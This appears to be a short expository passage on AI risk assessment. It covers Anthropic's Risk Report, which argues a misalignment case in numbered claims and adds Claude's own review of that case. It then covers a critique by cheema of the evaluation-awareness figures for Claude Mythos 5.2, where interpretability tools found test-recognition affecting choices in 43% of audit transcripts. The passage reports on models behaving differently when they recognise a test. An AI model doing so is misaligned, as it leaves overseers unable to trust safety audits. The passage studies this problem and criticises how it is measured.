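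Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in numbered claims about the models' ability to act covertly, experience with earlier models, the training process, and safeguards that would limit the harm. A separate section follows with Claude's own review of the assessment, and the system card for Mythos 5.1 has a similar section. A model's criticism of an argument is safer to rely on than its answers about its own tendencies, because readers can check the criticism.

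Behavioural audits have a related weakness, since a model that recognises a test may act differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of its audit transcripts, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.
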